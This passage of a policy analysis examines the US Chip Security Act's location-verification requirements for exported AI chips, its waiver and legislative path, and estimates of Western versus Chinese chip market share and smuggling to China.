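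The list limits what the Act directs Commerce to do, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing the things listed, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. An administration that wanted to require kill switches would need authority from another law, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute. The Foundation for American Innovation is right that the Chip Security Act contains no kill switch, but the Act does not guarantee buyers that Washington won't demand one later.

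The Act also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs "physical changes to hardware". The July 2025 draft had excluded any "hardware-based" location mechanism. Opponents could have used that wording against ping checks, which rely on a secret key inside the chip. Under the June wording, Commerce can require a check that uses the existing key and new firmware. A new circuit or antenna would be added only if chip companies did so voluntarily or another law required it.

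The Act exempts chips inside the United States. This spares American data centres the expense of location checks, but it also means a smuggler could buy chips in Texas that aren't subject to the checks and ship them abroad without a licence.

### Later enhancements

Commerce would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms, including protection against tampering, within two years of enactment and again in each of the next three years. For each method, it would have to estimate the cost, whether the method would slow the chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat on a large scale. The cost of defeating a security measure is a good test of it, because a check that costs more to defeat than the smuggled chips are worth will stop most smugglers.

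The Secretary may require an enhancement within two years of each assessment. If Commerce used all the time available, the first enhancement would arrive at the end of 2030 and the last at the end of 2033. This matters for the closing-window argument because the versions of the check most likely to withstand a determined state might arrive only after several more generations of chips had gone on sale.

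The June text no longer lists workload verification or changes to a chip's functionality as subjects for study, but Commerce could still study both because the text includes "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The clause on kill switches and geofencing also applies to enhancements, but it does not mention workload monitoring, which can be done without hindering a chip. The text therefore leaves workload monitoring more open than the other functions that worry foreign buyers.

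### A requirement that may add nothing to the chip

Because audits and attestations can satisfy the Act, many of the chips it covers may need no new features. Commerce could leave most chips unchanged by accepting attestations from American cloud companies, sending auditors to the largest foreign data centres, and reserving ping checks for new buyers in countries where smuggling is common.

Allowing audits instead of a location feature weakens the backdoor objection, because an inspector's visit cannot put a backdoor in a chip. But Nvidia might install the same firmware on every chip rather than maintain two versions, in which case buyers who had chosen audits would get the location feature anyway. Industry groups also object to the mere impression of government control, which a law could create whatever its details.

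The same flexibility weakens the case for acting now. Premise 2 of the closing-window argument assumes that a chip's designer has to add the location check. If Commerce relies on audits, designers don't have to add anything, and auditors could start in 2030 almost as easily as in 2027. Passing the Act this winter would give Commerce a legal power, a deadline and perhaps a register. Supporters who want the check on the chips would still have to persuade Commerce to require it in the final rule.

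### The waiver

The argument about market share appears in the Act itself. Under the June text, Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. The Secretary can waive any of the Act's requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and finding that:

1. the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
2. they are inconsistent with American national security interests; and
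3. the government's other export-control powers have failed to deal with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the Act does not cover.

A waiver requires all three findings. At least 30 days before issuing one, the Secretary must send the relevant committees of Congress a written notice with a "detailed quantitative analysis" of the reasons. The waiver does not need the committees' approval, and the text sets no expiration date for it.

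The third finding would let Commerce drop the requirement once enough foreign chips are available, because it would then burden American companies while missing much of the world's computing. People who want the checks soon and people who wanted a way out both seem to have expected foreign chips to reach that point. The waiver also addresses part of the critics' case, because Commerce could stop requiring location checks without a new law if they drove buyers to Chinese suppliers. By then, however, the buyers would already have moved, and they might not come back.

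The text does not define "sufficient volume," and a great deal depends on what it means. A million Huawei chips installed in China would increase the worldwide total but might not tempt a buyer in Malaysia who could not get one. Commerce could also count either a year's sales or all the chips in use. Sales change much faster, so a waiver based on them could come years earlier. Congress might not see the trend coming, because the text does not require Commerce to publish its yearly assessment or send it to anyone.

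The July 2025 draft had a narrower path to a waiver. Commerce first had to issue a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and then find that the rule had not solved the problem. The June text instead cites "any and all authorities" under the 2018 statute. Taken literally, this is a harder test, because Commerce would have to show that all its powers were insufficient. In practice, the Secretary decides whether the test is met, and a company losing sales would have a reason to press for a waiver every year.

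### The defence bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill, every year, so sponsors of smaller bills want to attach them to it. In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in its manager's amendment, a package of changes negotiated among senior senators. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months and give Congress a say in export decisions. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and apply American controls to their companies if they did not. By slowing Chinese chipmakers, it could also allow more time to introduce location checks while Western chips still dominate.

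The administration's position has been unclear. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification on advanced AI chips to keep them out of countries of concern. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar presents the Act as a way to carry out that plan, and Huizenga credits the administration with technical help. But the Act goes further than the plan by making verification a legal requirement. When three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August supporting the three bills, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills.

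The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version stalled until after the November elections. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter urging Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition.

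On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that negotiators could release the whole package within days. They had not released it as of 4 December. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the President sign it.

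Negotiators may have had to reconcile two different texts. Roll Call describes Cotton's Senate bill as requiring location tracking on advanced chips and requiring exporters to report diverted chips. The June House text requires neither outright. American chip designers will have to add a location check if the final version follows the Senate bill, whereas Commerce will decide during 2027 whether to require one if it follows the House text.

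## Whether Western dominance in AI chips is ending

Premise 1 of the closing-window argument treats Western dominance as one thing that will decline. It covers at least three: the Western share of the AI chips that China buys, the Western share of those that other countries buy, and the Western share of the world's total AI computing power. Legal sales to China have almost stopped. Sales elsewhere are growing very fast, and the Western share of total computing power could rise even while Chinese factories increase their output. ("Western" refers to the designers, since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan.)

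Much of the evidence comes from Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia sells most of the chips and has to report its revenue to investors. But those accounts cover only Nvidia's sales, and calculating a market share also requires everyone else's. Estimates of Chinese production are much rougher.

### Sales to China

In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell and includes the H200. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors without explaining why that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

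Faisal mentions $2.4 billion from "less-advanced" chips and an end to H200 sales. Both statements concern the same family of chips, Hopper, so they don't imply that Nvidia still has another product to sell in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also describes the $2.4 billion as licensed Hopper sales.

That sum was only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter, but it was still a sharp rise. In its report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) put Hopper shipments to China at less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which works out at under $0.9 billion. By October 2025, licensed sales of the H20 had brought in only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

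secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's outlook for the quarter to 31 January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August about a quarter in which those sales then brought in $2.4 billion. The company presumably leaves Chinese sales out because it can't predict what the two governments will allow. Kress's statement that shipments have stopped is firmer evidence, though the halt may not be permanent.

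The $2.4 billion China figure appears in commentary that Nvidia filed with its results on 17 November, but the full quarterly report is late. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, describes the notice of delay that Nvidia filed on 4 December. The company had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls and is re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. It told the regulator that the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past financial statements. The China figure could still change, but only an enormous change would affect the argument.

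Both governments are limiting these sales. The American licences cover what Nvidia calls "small amounts" of H200s for particular customers, and Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, has restricted imports. By August Nvidia had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed. Each chip also has to go through the United States for inspection, which triggers a 25% tariff that Nvidia has been unable to pass on to its customers.

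The low sales are therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese chips are as good as the H200. Chinese companies' demand for computing power is growing, and AsiaOne reports that several of the largest internet companies recently obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

A fifth is a rough upper limit on Nvidia's recent share of the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported Huang's estimate that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year. Four quarters at $2.4 billion, Nvidia's best recent quarter, would make $9.6 billion, about a fifth of that. Huang had a reason to make the market sound large, because he wanted Washington to reopen it, but it has probably grown since, and it also includes the sales that Chinese companies would have kept. Nvidia's share was therefore probably below a fifth even in that quarter, and with shipments stopped its share of legal sales is close to zero.

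Smuggled chips add to the Western share but are not reported as sales to China. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over three months. If smuggling has continued at anything like that rate, it now accounts for most of the new Western chips entering the country. At that rate, smuggling would total $4 billion a year, which is still small compared with the market Huang described.

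According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. If the chips exist and Beijing admits them, the Western share of Chinese purchases will jump, at least briefly. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show less than $3.3 billion in licensed Hopper sales over the two most recent quarters. If those 600,000 chips had produced all of that revenue, they would have sold for under $5,500 each, while H200s sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, intermediaries may have bought them elsewhere, or the number may be wrong.

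The window for new sales in China has already mostly closed. If the AI Overwatch Act became law this month, it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there until at least the middle of 2028. The Western share of chips in use in China will fall more slowly, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia hardware for years and will keep using it. But the Chip Security Act's main requirement, a location check, applies to exports, and Nvidia now exports almost nothing to China that the check could cover.

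### What Chinese factories can supply

Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members of Congress to vote for the Chip Security Act, quotes these figures without explaining how McGuire measured power. The measure matters because a chip that performs a fifth as many calculations per second may be less far behind on work that depends more on memory.

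Other, less precise evidence points the same way. Transformer reported in 2025 that the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia was rumoured to be planning for China, would have about half the performance of the B300 and still beat anything available there. That implies at least a twofold gap between the B300 and the best chips available in China. Nvidia has since begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so McGuire's forecast for American chips appears to be on schedule.

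Chinese AI developers also seem to think that Chinese chips lag behind Western ones. FDD Action cites a Reuters report from February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. DeepSeek would have had less reason to take that risk if good domestic chips had been available.

Huawei finds it hard to catch up partly because Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking equipment. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China, so Chinese factories print the finest features with older machines, in several passes. Each pass takes time and can add defects, so fewer chips on each silicon wafer work.

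Memory is the other main constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate production, and the US government has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Chinese factories could therefore make more processors than they have the memory to complete.

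Chinese output is growing nonetheless. Transformer described reported plans to triple the country's production of AI chips in 2026, and noted the momentum of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Plans are weaker evidence than a count of finished chips, but such counts can also be misleading. FDD Action notes that TSMC is under investigation after some of its chips turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Any count of Huawei's sales that includes such processors overstates what Chinese factories can make on their own.

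Those factories also still depend on foreign suppliers. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Faisal, although the machines it sells there make many kinds of chip besides AI processors. The MATCH Act would restrict both sales and servicing by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have replaced the bill's complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

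### Sales in other countries

Nvidia's revenue shows no sign that buyers outside China are leaving. Excluding the $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips, its data-centre revenue in the October quarter was about $105 billion, up from a total of about $51 billion a year earlier, when it was selling very little to China under licence.

Of the latest figure, $60.1 billion came from what Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Most of them are American and unlikely to consider Huawei. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other enterprises, and grew by 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer. It includes sales to governments building national AI systems, which are among the buyers most likely to worry about foreign control. But many of the other customers in this group are American, so its growth is only indirect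 evidence about buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf.

Chinese AI chip exports, growing from a small base, could rise quickly for several years before they threatened Western dominance. Suppose Chinese chips made up 1% of purchases outside China last year, and their sales then tripled while Western sales doubled. Western companies would lose market share despite doubling their sales, but their share would fall only from 99% to about 98.5%.

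Nvidia's revenue figures by country cannot show whether this has started, because the company assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion in the October quarter, according to Second Order by TKN, and contractors there build Nvidia's chips into servers. A chip running in Johor could appear in the accounts as a sale to Taiwan.

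Chinese companies probably have few chips to spare for export. Beijing is restricting H200 imports while demand for computing power is rising, so domestic buyers can absorb much of what Huawei makes. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei remained far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. Beijing could still send some chips abroad to win over a friendly government. A few thousand would hardly affect the Western share, but they might give other governments a working example to copy.

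A shortage of Western chips could also help their competitors. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August, and a buyer facing a long wait for Blackwells might accept slower chips sooner. To prevent this, Nvidia has raised its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. It apparently expects sales to keep growing, but some foreign customers may still get their orders late.

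Software could weaken Nvidia's position more gradually. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose demand if popular open-source models ran mainly on competitors' hardware. A Chinese model designed to run best on Huawei chips would give its users a reason to buy those chips, even if Nvidia's were faster in general.

Western dominance in AI chips does not look close to ending outside China, where market share matters most for catching smugglers. To take a large share there, Chinese companies would need to satisfy much of China's demand, obtain enough memory and persuade foreign buyers to accept weaker chips, which seems unlikely within the next year or two.

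### The world's total computing power

To estimate each side's share of computing power, a researcher multiplies the number of chips each side has made by their performance. Counting chips alone would overstate Chinese companies' strength. Suppose, for illustration, that they made 25 chips for every 100 Western ones, and that McGuire's ratios applied to the average chip as well as to the best.

| Chinese chips per 100 Western chips | Western performance advantage | Chinese share of new computing power |
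|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 times | 4.8% |
| 25 | 17 times | 1.4% |
| 75 | 17 times | 4.2% |

In this example, tripling Chinese output does not quite make up for the wider performance gap, even though Western output stays flat. To supply a tenth of new computing power, Chinese companies would have to make about 56 chips for every 100 Western ones at the fivefold gap, and about 189 at the seventeenfold gap.

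The gap between average chips is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. Blackwell still made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in the July quarter, and Rubin will take time to replace it. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how the two trends work against each other than for predicting the Chinese share.

The world's total also includes chips from earlier years, but the market is growing too fast for them to keep the Western share from changing quickly. If sales double every year, the latest year's sales make up about half of everything ever sold. A Western share of 95% would then fall to 85% after a single year in which only 75% of new computing power was Western. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, the same year would reduce the share only to 91%. Supporters of the closing-window argument are right that dominance could disappear quickly, but present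 sales and performance figures show no sign that this has begun.

The Western share of the world's AI computing power is also a poor guide to how many chips location checks could cover. Much of that power is in American data centres, which the Chip Security Act exempts, so the share could stay very high while the checks covered a modest number of chips.

### What the widening gap means for the Act

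FDD Action uses McGuire's figures to explain why Chinese companies smuggle American chips. The figures support that point well, but they weaken the claim that time is short. If the best American chips are seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, smugglers will probably still want them in 2029. A check that took effect in 2029 would still apply to the chips China found hardest to replace.

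A supporter could reply that a wider gap makes every smuggled chip more valuable. By McGuire's figures, 10,000 of the best American chips would do the work of 50,000 of Huawei's best today and 170,000 in 2027. This is a good reason to stop smuggling soon. But the reason would be just as strong if Western dominance were certain to last fifty years, so it supports the Act but not premise 1.

The forecast may also be wrong, or the gap may narrow after 2027. Huawei can make up for some of the difference by linking more chips together, though this uses more electricity, and China may obtain better equipment or learn to make better memory. Anyone who expects the gap to narrow has a stronger case for acting quickly, but can't also rely on the seventeenfold figure.

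Western chip sales in China collapsed because of government decisions, so they could collapse even as the performance gap between Western and Chinese chips widened. The collapse creates urgency mainly for people who want lasting influence over Chinese computing. They would first need Western companies to resume large-scale chip sales to China, which the AI Overwatch Act would make harder.

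## Whether waiting makes the check harder to fit

According to premise 2, only a chip's designer can fit the check, so every year of waiting puts more chips out of reach. How many depends on whether the designer puts the check in firmware or in a circuit. New firmware can add the check to a chip already running in Johor, but a new circuit can only be included in chips made after engineers have designed it in.

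### Firmware and new silicon

Nvidia's recent chips already contain the secret key that a ping check needs, so adding the check requires only new software. IAPS concluded that designers could add a software-only check in the near future, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that this could take as little as six months. Transformer adds that it is unclear how long a systematic rollout would take. Six months is best read as an optimistic estimate for writing and releasing the update, which data-centre operators would then have to install.

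Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. Engineers have to design the circuit, simulate it and have a factory make trial chips, and a mistake can mean another round. Some critics of the Act's first version cited this lead time to argue that its 180-day deadline was unrealistic. That would be a fair objection if the check needed a new circuit, but it does not apply to firmware that uses the existing key.

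New silicon could still do things that firmware does badly, such as protecting the key from an owner with a well-equipped laboratory. Foster (2025) proposed circuitry that proves a chip's location, together with licences that expire, in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Representative Foster now plans a stricter bill for next year, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. An expiring licence works only if the owner can't remove it, which favours silicon over firmware.

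Delay matters more for a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. If designers learned at the start of 2028 which circuit they had to include, the first chips with it would go on sale in 2030 or 2031, and each year's delay in deciding would push those dates back by a year. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for this kind of check, but the June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require one, so passing the Act this winter would not settle which circuit designers must include.

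The Act's timetable is awkward even for firmware. If Commerce used all the time available, it would publish the final rule at the end of December 2027. A designer who needed six months to be ready by then would have to start by the end of June, before Commerce had published even a proposal. Nvidia could manage this because it has already written most of the code it would need.

### Evidence that designers can do it

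Nvidia demonstrated its optional location software privately in 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from that December. The software relies on the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove its identity. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, Nvidia intended to offer the software first on Blackwell chips and was looking at options for the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere. The independent demonstration on an H100, a Hopper chip, suggests that Hopper can support a check. It is less certain that Ampere can, so an update may not reach every old chip.

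On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs "in the field" and that non-American neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool is free. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

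This is the best evidence so far that a designer can add a location check without new silicon. But 100,000 chips is a small number for Nvidia. If all of its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter had come from chips at $50,000 each, it would have sold about 2.2 million of them. The 100,000 figure also measures only how many chips the tool covers, not how well it would work against an owner who wanted to fake a chip's location.

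Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private was more important before that announcement. MIT Technology Review published it on 12 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the details. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look feasible.

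Foster is also a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is better placed than most legislators to judge a technical answer. In 2025, before the bill existed, he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already had much of it built in. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." They are new, and "untested" is partly fair because the published measurements come from chips that nobody was trying to hide. "Potentially infeasible" is hard to defend now that Nvidia, the association's best-known member, requires some customers to use a location tool. But the association also represents other companies, and almost all the evidence concerns Nvidia. A designer whose chips had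 no suitable key would need new silicon, which could realistically take two or three years.

### A model of the installed stock

A small model can show how much of the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips in use at a given time, a late rule would miss. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The model assumes that every chip lasts exactly five years and that the check covers only chips sold after the rule begins.

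If sales are flat, each year's chips make up a fifth of the stock. If sales double every year, the five years of chips in use are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16, which adds up to 31.

| Years since the rule began | Covered, flat sales | Covered, sales doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 16 ÷ 31 = 52% |
| 2 | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | (16 + 8) ÷ 31 = 77% |
| 3 | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | (16 + 8 + 4) ÷ 31 = 90% |

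So far every new chip is Western. The closing-window argument expects that to change, so suppose that the Western share of new sales falls by ten percentage points a year, from 90% in 2027 to 50% in 2031, and that the rule covers only Western chips. With 2027's total sales counted as 1 unit, Western sales are:

| Year | Western share | Western sales, flat market | Western sales, doubling market |
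|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2028 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 70% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2030 | 60% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 2031 | 50% | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | | 3.5 of 5 | 18.1 of 31 |

A rule that starts in 2027 covers all of these Western chips by the end of 2031, which is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 70% of the stock in a flat market and 18.1 ÷ 31 = 58% in a doubling one. A rule that starts in 2029 misses the first two rows. It covers 1.8 ÷ 5 = 36% or 15.6 ÷ 31 = 50%. The same sums for every starting year give:

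| Rule starts | Share of 2031 stock covered, flat market | Share of 2031 stock covered, doubling market |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70% | 58% |
| 2028 | 52% | 55% |
| 2029 | 36% | 50% |
| 2030 | 22% | 41% |
| 2031 | 10% | 26% |

Waiting from 2027 to 2029 reduces the share of chips in use in 2031 that the rule covers by 34 percentage points if annual sales are flat, but by only 8 if they double each year. The chips sold in those two years make up 2 of the 5 units in use in 2031 if sales are flat, and 3 of the 31 if sales double. Delay matters less when sales grow fast because the chips that a late rule misses soon become a small part of the total. Fast growth also makes an early rule less valuable, since more of the chips in use in 2031 were sold in years when the Western share was low.

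The present market looks more like the doubling case, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly doubled over the past year. Revenue is very unlikely to keep doubling every year until 2031. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $430 billion a year, and four more doublings would bring it to nearly $7 trillion. Computing power could keep doubling for longer, because each generation of chips provides more of it per dollar. The actual figures probably lie between the two columns.

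A start in 2027 is no longer very realistic, because the Act would give Commerce until the end of that year to impose the requirement. The practical choice is between starting in 2028 and starting later. One more year of testing would reduce coverage by 16 points in the flat case and by 5 in the doubling case.

These figures describe the end of 2031, but coverage before then also matters. If sales had doubled every year since 2024, a rule from 2027 would cover (0.9 × 8 + 0.8 × 16) ÷ 31, or 65%, of the stock at the end of 2028, while a rule due in 2029 would cover none of it. In a flat market the gap would be 34 points. With fast growth, a delay therefore reduces coverage more while it lasts but less afterwards.

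The 2031 figure matters more if the goal is lasting influence over China's computing. If the goal is to deny China chips, those smuggled before then matter most, since a chip smuggled in 2028 will have trained Chinese models for three years by 2031. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, mentions an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If a check could stop even a tenth of that, each year of delay would let through about 22,500 more chips.

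### What the model omits

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that chips sold before the rule stay uncovered. If a rule started in 2029 and a firmware update reached half of the Western chips sold in the previous two years, coverage in 2031 would rise from 36% to 53% in the flat market and from 50% to 54% in the doubling market. If the update reached all of those chips, the delay would not have reduced coverage in 2031.

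A software update wouldn't reach every chip already exported, because the owner has to install it. Nvidia could encourage honest owners by making new software features depend on the update, but someone running smuggled chips would do without those features. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company now under investigation over suspected smuggling to China, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. (Megaspeed disputes the reports.) McGuire wants investigators to establish how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia. An update released now could let honest owners there account for their chips, leaving investigators fewer to trace, but it would not find chips already in China.

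Nvidia has reason to test a new circuit much longer than new firmware, because it can correct a firmware mistake with another update, while a mistake in silicon may stay until the chip is scrapped. A bad firmware update sent to a million chips at once could still stop data centres working or give attackers a way in. Releasing the update to a few thousand chips first would catch many of these faults within months.

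The model also doesn't account for an agreed standard. If companies agreed on the format of the messages, the signatures and the way to turn delays into distances, one network of landmark servers could check chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's rivals would presumably accept that more readily than a system on Nvidia's own servers.

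In principle, Chinese designers could adopt the standard too. In the doubling market, non-Western designers sell 12.4 units of chips from 2029 to 2031, and a two-year delay loses 2.5 units of Western chips. The delay would make up for that loss if it produced a standard that rivals put on about a fifth of their chips. It could not do so in the flat market, where the delay loses 1.7 units and rivals sell only 1.2 in those years. This benefit is speculative, because Huawei would probably need an agreement between the two governments before it let an American-designed system check its chips. It is also irrelevant to denial, which does not depend on knowing where Huawei's chips are.

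A hurried check could do lasting damage. If the first version flagged thousands of chips that were where they should be, or if a researcher extracted a chip's key and used it to answer the check from the wrong country, opponents would cite the failure against every later version. Honest buyers would remember the disruption, and Commerce might settle for paper attestations. The risk depends on what happens when a chip fails the check. An imperfect check can improve with use if the first failures lead only to a question from an official, but it needs to work from the start if they block the next shipment.

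### Testing first or starting now

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to request a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any law was passed. They warned that the requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals," according to Transformer. The request has merit, because nobody knows how many false alarms the check would produce in Southeast Asia, and too many could make the system useless.

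The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale." It calls this a Catch-22, since companies cannot validate a check at that scale until they have deployed it. It also quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop." The Catch-22 is real if the standard of proof is global deployment, but a smaller trial is still possible, and Nvidia's 100,000 chips could supply much of the data for one.

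Companies that volunteer for a trial will mostly be honest ones, so a voluntary trial could measure false alarms but would provide little evidence about evasion. To test evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security could give a few dozen chips to a team of security researchers and pay them to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. This would take months, cost little and need no new law.

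CSET proposes that regulators begin with a flexible rule requiring each responsible company to pick its own method. After a testing period, the bureau could make one method compulsory or leave the choice open. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that a method should qualify only if it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET judges that only physical inspections and ping checks now meet those criteria. In the more than 10 million scenarios the team simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. That result depends on assumptions about how smugglers behave, but it suggests that a trial need not spend long deciding which methods to compare.

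The June text of the Act leaves room for this approach, though it fits less well with an open-ended review. The industry groups made their request 17 months ago, and a one-year review begun then would already be finished. A review with no end date would also suit any company that simply wanted to avoid the requirement.

One good reason to test before the law passes is that the first rule may use only techniques that are already feasible at enactment. But ping checks are already on the Act's list, and a trial would mostly settle how to run them: how many landmark servers to install, how long to wait before flagging a chip, and what an owner must do after a failure. Postponing the Act would probably mean waiting for next year's defence bill, which is a long delay to accept for a wider choice of methods. McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass three measures strengthening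 export controls by the end of the year.

Commerce could instead use 2027 for the trial, starting with new and recently sold chips in Malaysia and Singapore, and publish the false alarm rate before it writes the final rule. If the results were poor, it could rely on inspections in 2028 and try again, though in the model each of the first two years of delay lowers later coverage by 5 to 16 points. If the results were good, it could immediately require ping checks from the riskiest buyers and leave requirements for new chip designs to a later law, which could give designers enough time to comply.

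## What knowing the location of chips would achieve

Premise 3, that it is worth knowing where the chips are, is easiest to test for export control, because court papers and customs records document smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

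In his more guarded written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. If that is right, the chips disappear after Nvidia has sold them to a server maker or cloud company. Nvidia knows least about that part of the supply chain, so it would learn the most from location checks there.

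### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The most thorough estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

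Epoch AI blended two estimates to reach this figure. The first starts from known cases of diversion, discounts them for allegations that may be false, and scales them up for undetected cases. Its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000.

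Much of the uncertainty comes from one guess, the share of smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have discovered. Epoch AI allows anything from 10% to 80%. If 200,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, the total smuggled there would be 250,000 if that share is 80%, but 2 million if it is 10%.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
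| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |

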